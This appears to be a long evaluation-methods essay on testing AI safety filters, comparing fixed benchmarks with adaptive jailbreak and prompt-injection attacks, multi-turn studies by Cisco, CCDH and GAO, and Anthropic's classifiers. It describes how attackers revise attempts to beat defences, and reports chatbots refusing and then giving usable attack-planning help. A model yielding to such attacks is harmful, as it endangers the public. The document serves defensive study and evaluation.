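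A fall of 57 points is too large for this to explain completely. The preprint is reasonable evidence that a score of 91% on public sets does not predict how a filter will handle disguised requests, but it is poor evidence for ranking filters. Young suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B may be a better choice than Qwen3Guard where an organisation expects new attacks, because its score hardly fell. But it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set and blocked roughly a third of the harmless ones.

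NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B answered the prompt as a chatbot would, instead of classifying it, in 13.6% of its responses, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did the same in 11.1%. A product that only looks for the word "unsafe" in the filter's reply would let such prompts through. The accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on the wording of the standard instructions around each prompt, so the tester has to use the product's exact wording.

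### Twelve defences against attackers who revise

Young's prompts were new, but he did not change them once he had written them. He sent only single messages, and attacks spread over a conversation need separate tests. A more demanding test uses an adaptive attack, in which the attacker revises the attack based on how the control responds.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection in this way. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The defences fall into four groups:

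- Prompting defences (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO) add or rearrange text around the request. Prompt Sandwiching, for instance, repeats the user's request after the untrusted material so that the model doesn't lose sight of it.
- Training defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) train the model itself on examples of attacks.
- Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor) use a separate model to detect attacks.
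- Secret-knowledge defences (Data Sentinel and MELON) run a hidden check. Data Sentinel tells a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the suspect text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably taken control of it.

The attackers were automated search programs, models that learnt to attack by trial and error, and people. All of them repeatedly proposed attacks, scored the results and revised the most promising attempts.

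Nasr and colleagues assumed that an attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. After each attempt on a filter, the search program received the filter's verdict and confidence score. The learning attackers received the methods section of the paper describing the defence. In practice, however, the search program stopped after 800 attempts on a case, and the learning attackers had 32 sessions of five attempts each.

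Most of the search results come from 80 cases in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI assistant uses tools such as email and calendars while a third party plants text to divert it. The table gives attack success rates by goal, so a case counts as a success if any of up to 800 attempts worked. The defences ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model, and Data Sentinel, which the team tested with a learning attacker on a different benchmark.

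| Defence | Group | Earlier result, fixed attacks | Result, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | | 30% (retest) | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% (retest) | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21% (retest) | 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 2% (original report) | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% (retest) | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% (retest) | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% (retest) | 71% |
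| Model Armor | Filter | 28% (retest) | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret knowledge | Almost no missed attacks (original report) | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | 0% (retest) | 89% |

In the table, "Original report" marks a figure from the people who proposed the defence. "Retest" marks a figure that Nasr and colleagues got by running AgentDojo's standard fixed attack, and some of these are well above zero. According to the team, most of the 12 defences were originally reported to have attack success rates close to zero. The table omits three of the defences. Learning attackers succeeded against RPO 98% of the time, against Circuit Breakers 100% of the time, and against StruQ in every case the team tried.

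The results for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini show the fixed test's flaw most clearly. With no defence, the standard attack succeeded in 0% of cases and the search program in 75%, so a defence that did nothing would have earned a perfect score on the fixed test. With the defences in place, the search program's success rate ranged from 47% for Spotlighting to 81% for Protect AI. Some of the defences may therefore have helped a little.

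PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but at a price. The share of ordinary tasks that the assistant completed fell from 74% to 39%.

### Five hundred people

The team also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text to plant in the assistant's material, watched its reasoning and its use of tools, and tried again. They were not told whether a defence was in place. Every challenge was beaten by at least one participant.

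Most individual submissions failed, though. In one challenge, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence, and 0.4% succeeded with MELON. MELON looks like a strong defence if we measure the share of attempts that succeeded, but it failed if we measure whether anyone achieved the attack's goal.

Human participants and the search program both attacked 29 of the scenarios. As a group, the participants succeeded in all 29, while the program succeeded in 69%. The comparison gave the people an advantage, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario and the program had a single run. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

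### Does the argument hold?

Nasr and colleagues conclude that a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed test set is not good evidence that a defence is robust. They argue that a defence should withstand an attacker who knows how it works and keeps trying, and that a fixed set is no substitute for testing against such an attacker. They also note that defences that scored well on fixed sets failed when tested this way.

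The claim about fixed sets is the easiest to accept. Most defences tested on a public set are newer than its attacks, so the attacks weren't designed to exploit those defences' weaknesses. Developers can train against the attacks. An attack may also be so weak against a given model that surviving it is no evidence that the defence works, as the GPT-5 Mini result shows.

The evidence that the defences failed is strong, but the table does not give a clean before-and-after comparison because the fixed attack used one template, while the search program had up to 800 attempts. Some of the increase could come from repetition alone. Revision clearly mattered in at least one case. The learning attacker failed against Data Sentinel at first, then found a few attempts that partly worked and refined them into one that beat it. Automated scoring can mistake a failed attack for a success, but the team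 checked the successful attacks by hand.

The team skipped defences that plan all of the assistant's actions before it reads any untrusted material, because in most of the chosen scenarios planted text could not change the plan and the attack was bound to fail. These defences work more like permission checks, and they suit fewer tasks. Nearly all of the 12 defences that failed depend on a model to recognise or resist an attack, so the results don't show that every defence fails.

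*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises an earlier study by Zhan and colleagues, in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of the eight injection defences tested. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, found a smaller effect. On a small Qwen model, they averaged the success rate of the strongest attack on each of several older defences, which rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. This gap may be too large, because they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that they had selected as vulnerable.

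### The objection about effort

The premise about the attacker is the most disputable. Hardly any company's assistant will face hundreds of people competing for prizes, or an attacker who can read the filter's confidence score. Locks and alarms are worth buying even though a skilled burglar with enough time can get past them. On this view, a defence is useful if it raises the number of attempts an attacker needs from one to several hundred, and a test that allows unlimited effort does not show that benefit.

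Nasr and colleagues reply that they set out to learn whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. Security researchers conventionally assume a capable attacker who knows the design, so that a good result reflects a strong defence rather than a weak tester. They accept that a defence can legitimately rely on attacks needing too much computing power. Encryption does this, because breaking it would take more computing power than anyone has, but a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of rented processors doesn't offer that kind of protection.

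The paper's own data show that successful attacks took far less than unlimited effort. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, when the search program succeeded, it needed a median of 14 attempts to get past either Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching, 20 for MELON and 46 for PIGuard. The highest median for any combination of defence and model was 110.

Whether a real attacker gets 46 attempts depends on the product. Suspending accounts after a few suspicious requests might stop someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot. It does much less against prompt injection, because the attacker can practise on their own copy of the product and send the victim only the attack that works. However, this requires access to something close to the victim's set-up, and a company's private filter may be hard to copy.

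Testers can avoid much of this dispute by reporting separate results for attackers of different strengths. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used teams of AI agents that shared notes as they searched for a working injection. Every model they attacked, including four versions of Gemini, was significantly less resistant when the attacking agents were more capable. Separate results let buyers look at the ones that match the attackers they expect, whether casual or determined.

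The team at Google DeepMind wanted to measure whether the model follows planted instructions, not whether it recognises dangerous ones, so they gave the agents harmless goals, such as getting a tutoring assistant to log someone's vital signs. The results therefore do not measure harm directly, and a model that obeys a harmless planted instruction might refuse a harmful one. The team answers that attackers can build a harmful action out of steps that each look harmless. They also switched off the protections that Google places around Gemini, so the results apply to the model alone.

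### Defences from 2026

Several newer defences have done much better under adaptive attack, mostly in tests by their own developers. RETA, built by He and colleagues, trains a model to reason at each step about whether its next action follows from what the user asked for. A simulated attacker supplies the training examples and is rewarded for variety, so that the model learns to resist more than one kind of attack. Each of six kinds of adaptive attack succeeded less than 10% of the time, and the average success rates for the two models tested were 2.92% and 3.75%.

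Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, report even lower figures for a filter against jailbreaks. The filter asks a model to grade each request for harm on a scale from 0 to 100, then again for harmlessness, and combines the two grades. It uses the probability the model gives each number, not just the number it would print. On average, 2.51% of attacks passed the filter, and 0.11% also got a harmful answer from the model behind it. The filter blocked 1.91% of harmless requests. An automated search aimed directly at the filter found no attack that passed it.

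In the same experiments, one set-up of Meta's Llama Guard let 70% of attacks past, but only 9.2% succeeded. With no filter, just under 10% succeeded, so the low success rate was due almost entirely to the model's own refusals.

No separate team with its own methods and a reason to want the defence to fail has yet tested RETA or SelfGrader. Such a team defeated the earlier 12 defences. Data Sentinel's developers had also tested it against adaptive attacks and reported almost no misses. Developers can test their own work honestly and still overlook the weakness that an outsider would try first.

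The word "adaptive" covers very different tests. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports strong results against two "adaptive" adversaries. One adds standard injection patterns to the end of known jailbreaks. The other targets a specific component of the defence, swapping words for synonyms to get past its check for similar prompts. Both are much weaker than a search that makes hundreds of attempts and uses feedback from the whole system. Outsiders often cannot run a stronger test. According to Kurakin and colleagues, most research teams do not release their adaptive attackers for fear of misuse, and the only open one that others can reproduce has a very low success rate even against the previous generation of models. A claim that a defence survived adaptive attack means little unless it specifies the attacker, the number of attempts and the feedback the attacker received.

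One result supports moving controls out of the model. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker launched more than 20,000 attacks to extract secrets from systems with nine different defence set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. When ordinary application code checked each answer before the user saw it, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks.

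If those attacks had been independent random trials, zero leaks would put the true leak rate below about 0.02% with 95% confidence (three divided by 15,000). But the attacker built each round on the last, so the figure applies only to this attacker. The task also suited the method because the developer knew in advance exactly which secrets must not appear, whereas no such list exists for threatening letters. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a common test, with an attacker who knows the policy, for defences that control an assistant's actions from outside the model. It treats whether these defences would withstand a strong attack as still open.

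### What fixed sets are still good for

A fixed test set is the right tool for finding regressions, which are faults caused by a change to the product. If the prompts stay the same and the score drops after an update, the update is the likely cause. An adaptive test is poor at this because the attacker does something different each time.

The comparison should look at individual prompts as well as totals. Young uses a method called McNemar's test to compare filters, and it works equally well for two versions of one filter. The tester ignores every prompt on which the versions agree. If *b* is the number that only the old version got right and *c* the number that only the new one got right, the statistic is

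(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

If the two versions were equally good, a value above about 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Suppose that, out of 500 stored attacks, the old version alone blocked 25 and the new version alone blocked 10. The block rate has dropped by three percentage points and the statistic is 225/35, or 6.4, so the drop is probably real. If the numbers were 100 and 85, the drop would still be three points, but the statistic would be 225/185, or 1.2, which could easily be chance. The tester would still want to know why the two versions disagreed on 185 prompts.

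Fixed sets also work well for measuring false positives. People with ordinary requests don't revise them to get them blocked, so the tester needs a large, varied and stable sample of harmless prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter called QGuard that stopped every attack in their main comparison but also blocked nearly all harmless requests.

A bad result on a fixed set is also much more informative than a good one. If a filter misses attacks that have been public for years, it is weak, and no expert testing is needed to show that. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters have some practical value against unsophisticated attackers, and old public attacks are a fair test of that value.

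Maintainers of the test set should keep part of it unpublished and out of the training data, and add attacks that succeed in adaptive tests or turn up in real use. Once developers have trained the filter on one of these attacks, as Sangfor did with the threats it found in 2026, rerunning that attack shows only whether the fix still works. Testers have to write new prompts with the same goal to find out whether the filter has learnt anything more general.

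## Testing chatbots through whole conversations: three outside studies

Young sent each filter one message at a time, and many public benchmarks test whole models the same way. But someone who wants forbidden material from a chatbot can keep talking after it refuses. In 2025 and 2026, a campaign group, a security vendor and a government audit office each tested how chatbots respond to users with harmful aims.

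### Teenagers, prompt banks and undercover auditors

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that presses technology companies to act on harmful content, ran its tests with the news network CNN between November and December 2025. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, researchers opened accounts as 13-year-old boys and tried 18 scenarios on ten chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. In these scenarios, the boys were planning school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* says the researchers designed the scenarios to reflect real attacks in the United States and the European Union.

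*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports tests of 15 closed models, which outsiders cannot download and run, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Both researchers work at Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts, 30,090 in total. They also analysed 1,456 conversations, containing 6,986 attacks, in which the attacker could change approach between turns.

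GAO, the congressional audit office, tested chatbots undercover in spring 2026, after Senator Maggie Hassan asked how people could misuse commercial AI tools. It published the results on 18 November 2026 in *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814). MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) explains that GAO used survey and web-traffic data to choose four widely used products (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok). It then randomly assigned two of them to a mass-casualty bombing scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. According to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, the auditors posed as ordinary users, and the developers did not know about the tests.

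CCDH and GAO used the same products as consumers, so their requests went through any account checks, filters and monitoring the company had in place. Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters and standing instructions that a finished product would add. Their figures can help a company building an assistant on one of these models judge how much to rely on the model's own refusals, but they don't measure how often an attack would succeed against the consumer versions of ChatGPT or Gemini.

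### One turn and several turns

Conley and Chang report attack success rates by attempt. Across the 15 models, the rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% when the attacker sent a single prompt, and from 7.89% to 88.30% over several turns. Although both ends of the range were higher over several turns, the rate rose for some models and fell for others.

| Model | Success rate, one turn | Success rate, several turns | Change in percentage points |
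|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |

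Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off had nearly the same rate on single prompts, about 34%. In conversation, Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate of all 15 models and Grok had the highest. A buyer who saw only the single-prompt scores would have thought the two models equally safe.

A one-turn test mainly checks whether a model recognises a harmful request made all at once. In a longer conversation, the attacker can hold back the harmful part until earlier answers have made it look like a natural next step, and can use each refusal as a clue about what to change. A model can be good at recognising a complete request but poor at noticing where a conversation is heading. Conley and Chang treat these as related but separate abilities and advise organisations to test both.

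They also cite Ren and colleagues, who found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability. A better one-turn score may therefore just mean that the model is more capable.

The two tests must have differed in more than length to produce the Nova results. An attacker with five turns can use the first to send the single prompt, so extra turns should not make success less likely if the goals are the same and the tester counts whole conversations. Many of the single prompts used ready-made templates for manipulating a model, and the Nova models may be unusually weak against these. The conversations relied on strategies such as role-play and gradual escalation, and Conley and Chang counted attacks within conversations, not whole conversations. The change for each model therefore reflects Cisco's choice of prompts as well as the effect of extra turns. A cleaner experiment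 would pursue the same list of goals with single prompts and with conversations.

The multi-turn rates may also look more reassuring than they should, because they count successful attacks, not conversations in which an attack succeeded. Each conversation contained an average of 4.8 attacks. If Claude Opus 4.5 received an equal share, its rate of 11.16% corresponds to about 52 successes in 466 attacks, over 97 conversations. Those successes could have occurred in as few as 11 or so conversations or as many as 52, so the attacker may have succeeded at least once in anywhere from about 11% to 54% of conversations. An organisation worried about persistent users needs the rate by conversation. Attacks in the same conversation also tend to succeed or fail together, so the published margins of error, which treat each attack as independent, are probably too narrow.

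Grok 4.1 Fast appears twice in the table because Conley and Chang tested it with and without its reasoning mode, which works through a problem before answering. The multi-turn rate was almost 45 points lower with reasoning on. A company that switched reasoning off to get faster answers could double its exposure without changing supplier, and its customers would not be able to tell.

Conley and Chang had previously tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. DIGIT reports that multi-turn attacks in that study succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts, reaching a success rate of 92.78% against Mistral Large-2. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the two researchers as claiming that the same pattern holds for closed models. This is true of most of the models in the table but not of the three from Amazon. The results better support the conclusion that testers cannot estimate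 a model's multi-turn rate from its one-turn rate, even roughly.

### What Cisco asks developers to publish

Conley and Chang want developers to publish one-turn and multi-turn attack success rates side by side, with the multi-turn rate broken down by the attacker's strategy. The average success rate across all 15 models ranged only from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for role-play, but within any one strategy the most and least vulnerable models were about 80 to 89 percentage points apart. A model with a good average may still be weak against one strategy, and an attacker who finds that strategy will keep using it.

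They turn this into three routines for organisations that release or deploy models:

- Publish the attack success rate for each of five strategies with every model release.
- Before deployment, rerun the three prompt templates and three types of content that caused the most failures, and consider holding the release if any of these rates has risen by more than three percentage points.
- Have a person review any model whose one-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points, as eight of the 15 did.

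They also ask developers to document how settings such as reasoning mode affect safety. They suggest that buyers could require both rates from a supplier or commission their own multi-turn tests before approving a model.

The breakdown by strategy is the most useful of these proposals, because a developer can act on it and a buyer can compare it with the attacks they expect. The 15-point rule is weaker because it flags Nova 2 Lite, which did best in conversation, and would pass a model that failed 60% of attacks in both tests. The three-point threshold is also doubtful. Conley and Chang set it just above the largest margin of error for a model's full set of 2,006 prompts, but each template accounts for only some of those prompts, so chance alone could move its rate by more than three points.

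The data are too sparse to break the results down much further. For most topics, each model faced only five multi-turn attacks, so its rate had to be a multiple of 20%. Conley and Chang warn against treating these figures as stable estimates for individual models.

Cisco has a commercial interest in the conclusion that models need more security testing, and it hosts its public leaderboard of models on the website for its product AI Defense. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it makes the details of the method more important. The team chose its prompts partly for their high success rates, so the results overstate how often a typical attack would work. Conley and Chang also relied on existing verdicts about which attacks had succeeded, without judging the answers again. Neither problem would easily explain a gap as large as the one between Nova 2 Lite and Grok, but either could affect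 the order of models a few points apart.

### What counts as helping

CCDH and CNN checked whether each response helped the would-be attacker, for example with advice on weapons or places. GMA News' *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'* reports that eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Engadget reports that the other two, Claude and My AI, refused most of the time. Only Claude also reliably discouraged the user from violence.

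A chatbot that assisted in 55% of its responses and one that assisted every time would both be among the eight that assisted in more than half. Eighteen scenarios per chatbot are enough to distinguish chatbots that usually refuse from those that usually help, but too few to rank them precisely.

The researchers had their imaginary users signal an interest in violence. Advice about hunting rifles may be harmless when a hunter asks for it but dangerous when the user has just talked about shooting people, so scorers have to read the whole conversation. A filter that reads only the latest message would let the question through. The result also depends on how plainly the user revealed the plan, because missing a faint hint is a much more forgivable mistake.

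The phrase in GMA News' headline came from DeepSeek at the end of a conversation about long-range rifles. It is a vivid example of a bad answer, but one example is not enough to tell how often DeepSeek gives such answers.

CCDH wants companies to change their products, which gives it a reason to prefer scenarios and scoring rules that produce alarming results. Gizmodo found the study eye-opening but apparently limited in scope and statistical rigour. However, Claude did well, so the test was not impossible to pass.

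CCDH's summary, which the research blog beSpacific posted as *Killer Apps*, also mentions a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had banned the suspect's account after staff flagged it for possible violence, but had not told the police. Scoring a chatbot's replies cannot show what a company does once it has detected a threat.

Cisco's prompts were all attacks and GAO's auditors were always after an attack plan, so neither study can give a false-positive rate.

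### The safeguards that GAO set off

GAO reported that its prompts triggered safeguards on all four products it tested, such as refusals, removal of information and account suspensions. The auditors got past these safeguards with common techniques and obtained usable information from each product in less than 12 hours.

Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* describes how both products in the bombing scenario refused initial requests but later complied. In the grid scenario, one product refused to help with obtaining materials and then gave the information anyway.

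Other measures came only after the auditors had read the chatbots' answers. International Business Times UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that one company suspended an auditor's account after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, though GAO could not tell whether they did so deliberately or because of errors. A suspension can still prevent further misuse, but it comes too late to stop a user from planning an attack if the planning is already finished.

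Because GAO worked covertly, the companies could not prepare for the auditors or treat their accounts differently, so the test covered account monitoring as well as the model and its filters. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that Anthropic told GAO it builds several layers of protection because it assumes any single one can fail. On each of the four platforms, the layers together failed to stop the auditors at least once.

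The drawback of covert testing is that outsiders cannot see inside the product. When an answer disappears, they don't know whether a filter removed it, a staff member deleted it or the website malfunctioned. The developer could find out from its logs, but only if someone told it which accounts to check.

A covert test also covers only the controls applied to the accounts it uses. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, told GAO that it applies different moderation policies to different users and regards paid US accounts, the kind GAO used, as lower risk than free or foreign ones. GAO may have faced lighter controls than some other users. A real attacker could also pay for a US account, though, so this does not make the test unrealistic. A fuller test would use each type of account and report the results separately.

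### Whether the plans would have worked

GAO staff checked the chatbots' information through research, surveillance of locations and interviews with experts. A bomb-squad commander reviewed one set of instructions and confirmed that the device would detonate, according to Cybernews. FedScoop reports that experts also thought the grid attacks would have an effect.

GAO called the plans "largely viable", though they contained mistakes, including inaccurate maps and a date that did not match the intended event. For safety, the auditors changed some of the checks and left some instructions untested. GAO claims only that the information could help someone plan an attack. Many other factors would affect whether a real attack succeeded.

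OpenAI objected that the report did not always separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what the auditors had added. The objection is serious because the auditors put the plans together from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience, so an expert who approves a finished plan may be approving a step that an auditor supplied. According to MeriTalk, GAO referred OpenAI to the additional information in its methodology and maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that could be used in an attack.

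GAO's answer supports the claim that a safeguard failed, since a single prohibited response from the chatbot would be enough to show that. It does not establish how much of each plan came from the chatbot. In a future test, the auditors could label the source of every step and first show the experts only the chatbot's text.

Readers cannot settle the matter themselves because GAO withheld its prompts, its methods of getting past the safeguards and the instructions it obtained. It also did not say which company's product gave which answers. Publishing the material could have helped someone carry out an attack, and Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, told Cybernews that staff had debated intensely whether to release the report.

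But the secrecy makes the products harder to fix. In October, Anthropic asked GAO for any further detail that would let it reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards, according to Scripps News. GAO had discussed more than 300 prompts with one of the companies, so it evidently could share details with developers confidentially. If GAO gave each developer the full transcripts from its own product, the developer could find the fault without the public getting a set of instructions.

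### Four successes and no failure rate

A single successful attempt to get past a safeguard proves that it can fail, and GAO had one for each product, so the small number of tests does not weaken this finding.

The failure rate in GAO's test depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. If each platform counts as one attempt, the auditors succeeded four times out of four. According to FedScoop, Walsh said that one company had looked at the 300-odd prompts individually and found that a third got harmless answers, a third got refusals and a third got redirected towards something less harmful. OpenAI acknowledged three responses that fell short of its policies. If those three were among the 325 responses it reviewed, the failure rate by response was under 1%, even though GAO got what it wanted.

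Even a careful count of bad responses can miss an attacker who builds a plan from several answers that each look harmless. A company could find very few violations in such a conversation.

The four successes also do not show how often other people would succeed. GAO tested each product with only one scenario, and its auditors may be more or less skilled than a typical attacker. Even if such attempts worked only half the time, four in a row would succeed one time in 16. GAO accepted Anthropic's criticism that there were too few trials for statistical significance. It also agreed that the results do not support comparisons between the products, because it tested them with different scenarios.

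The 12-hour figure has similar limits. It is an upper bound on how long these auditors took, and GAO notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The evidence doesn't support a news story that presents 12 hours as the time anyone would need.

### The missing comparison with web search

Anthropic also objected that GAO had no baseline for what the same people could have done without a chatbot. Without one, GAO could not estimate "uplift", the amount a tool adds to a user's existing ability to do harm. GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful, but that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its work.

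That reply is hard to reconcile with GAO's own summary. There, GAO concedes that the information was not new but claims a speed advantage, saying that the platforms turned the information into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". GAO timed the work with chatbots but, by its own account, did not measure how long it would take without them.

To measure uplift, researchers would randomly divide people of similar skill into two groups and give both the same goal and time limit. One group would have only web search, and the other would also have the chatbot. Experts would then grade the plans without knowing which group had written each one. If the chatbot group produced better plans, or equally good ones sooner, the difference would estimate the uplift. The researchers would need a safe substitute for the real task, because a realistic version would train dozens of people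 to plan an attack.

The objection does little to weaken the claim that the safeguards failed. OpenAI's published rules call for its models to refuse when the context shows illicit intent, even if the same information would be acceptable in another context, so a response can break the rules whether or not the information is on the web. In the first section's terms, the control did not meet its requirement.

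It is much stronger against claims about danger. Fixing the chatbot would prevent little harm if a determined person could assemble the same plan with a search engine in an afternoon, but the failure is serious if the work would otherwise take months and require contacts with experts. GAO's test does not settle which is true, because the experts confirmed that the information was good but did not show that it was hard to get.

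### A newer model and the same old prompts

All four companies said their products had improved since the tests. GAO had used consumer versions from the spring. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists these as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. According to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said that GAO had tested an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since made considerable safety improvements, including in its GPT-6 models.

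GAO accepts that its results apply only to the versions it tested, which is a good reason to test newer ones. But the public was using the tested versions at the time, and any careful test takes months to check and publish. If results could be set aside because the model was old, a company could dismiss every outside test by releasing models faster than auditors can write reports.

OpenAI ran its own test by sending the requests behind the 325 responses to GPT-6 Astra, a newer model. According to International Business Times UK, Astra generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives, and it refused the prompts that had led to the three responses OpenAI considered failures. GAO did not independently verify these results.

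This is useful evidence that OpenAI has fixed some specific weaknesses, but it is not an adaptive retest, because the auditors wrote their messages in response to the older ChatGPT. Suppose the older ChatGPT refused their tenth message and accepted a reworded eleventh, while Astra refuses both. A live auditor would study Astra's refusal and write a new twelfth message to get around it. The replay sends the old twelfth message, which responds to an answer Astra never gave.

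Pasting the older model's answers into the conversation would make the old messages fit, but Astra would then be continuing a conversation it might have stopped much earlier. In both versions of the replay, the auditors can't adapt their messages to Astra's answers. The replay also leaves out approaches that the auditors never tried because something else had already worked on the older model.

The replay is therefore a fixed test set, with the strengths and weaknesses described in the previous section. A proper retest would give new auditors the same goals, covert accounts on the current ChatGPT and at least 12 hours, and let them change tactics whenever it refused. They would start without the old prompts, then try those too. If several capable teams failed to reach those goals, OpenAI would have much better evidence that its safeguards had improved.

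### The three designs compared

| | CCDH and CNN | Cisco | GAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sample** | Ten consumer chatbots, 18 scenarios, November to December 2025 | 15 closed models without product filters, 30,090 single prompts, and 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations | Four consumer chatbots, two scenarios, one test per chatbot, spring 2026 |
| **Attacker** | Researchers posing as 13-year-old boys | Prompts chosen by Cisco; in conversations, an attacker who could adapt | Auditors posing as ordinary users, who kept trying after refusals |
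| **Scoring** | Whether each response assisted or discouraged the user | Whether each attack met its goal, using existing verdicts | Whether the information could help plan an attack, checked through research, surveillance and experts |
| **Result** | Eight of ten assisted in more than half of their responses | 2% to 65% success in one turn, 8% to 88% over several | Usable information from all four in under 12 hours each |
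| **Limits** | A campaign group led the study; only 18 scenarios per chatbot | Cisco sells AI security products; single prompts and conversations may differ in more than length; no results for finished products | No failure rate, ranking or web-search baseline; some details came from the auditors; outsiders cannot repeat the test |

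## A developer tests its own filter: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Unlike GAO and the other outside testers, a chatbot's developer can send the same attacks to the same model with a filter on and then off. Anthropic published such tests in January 2025 for content filters it calls Constitutional Classifiers, and in January 2026 for their successors.

The filters are meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, a narrower goal than blocking every bad answer. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a domain. The team reasoned that a novice building a weapon has to get through many steps, needs specific details and cannot check the answers, so a method that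 works on one question in ten is of little use. This reasoning applies less well to an expert, who may be missing only one step.

### From written rules to a filter

The "constitution" is a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content, written in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, forbidden content covers acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production, while allowed content includes lists of common medications and explanations of high-school chemistry. If the list didn't include allowed content, a filter could learn to block anything that mentions a chemical.

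The team turned the list into a filter in five steps:

1. A language model with no training in refusal writes requests that cover every category, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. A second model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, rephrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks.
4. A model invents further attacks from descriptions of known techniques, including attacks spread over a long conversation.
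5. The team trains the filters on all of this, together with harmless text collected from outside contractors.

If a new threat appears, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new examples without waiting for real ones.

The 2025 system had an input filter and an output filter. The output filter reads the answer while the main model is still writing it, and after each token (a word or part of a word) it estimates the probability *p* that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a cut-off, the answer stops there. The system cannot take back words the user has already read, so one high estimate is enough, and what counts after *T* tokens is the highest estimate so far:

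*s* = max(*p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*_T)

This score is the highest estimate so far and never falls, so one false alarm ends an otherwise harmless answer. During training, Sharma and colleagues gradually moved from grading each estimate separately to grading this score, and found that the filter performed better.

### A bounty on the prototype

The first version that outsiders attacked was a prototype. The team had trained its filters from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used them to guard that same model.

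Anthropic recruited the attackers through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for the flaws they find. About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405. It counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the filters blocked them at least three times. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the work (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). The estimate may be too high because it relies partly on self-reported hours.

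Each participant had to get answers to the same ten weapons questions. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many of the questions it answered.

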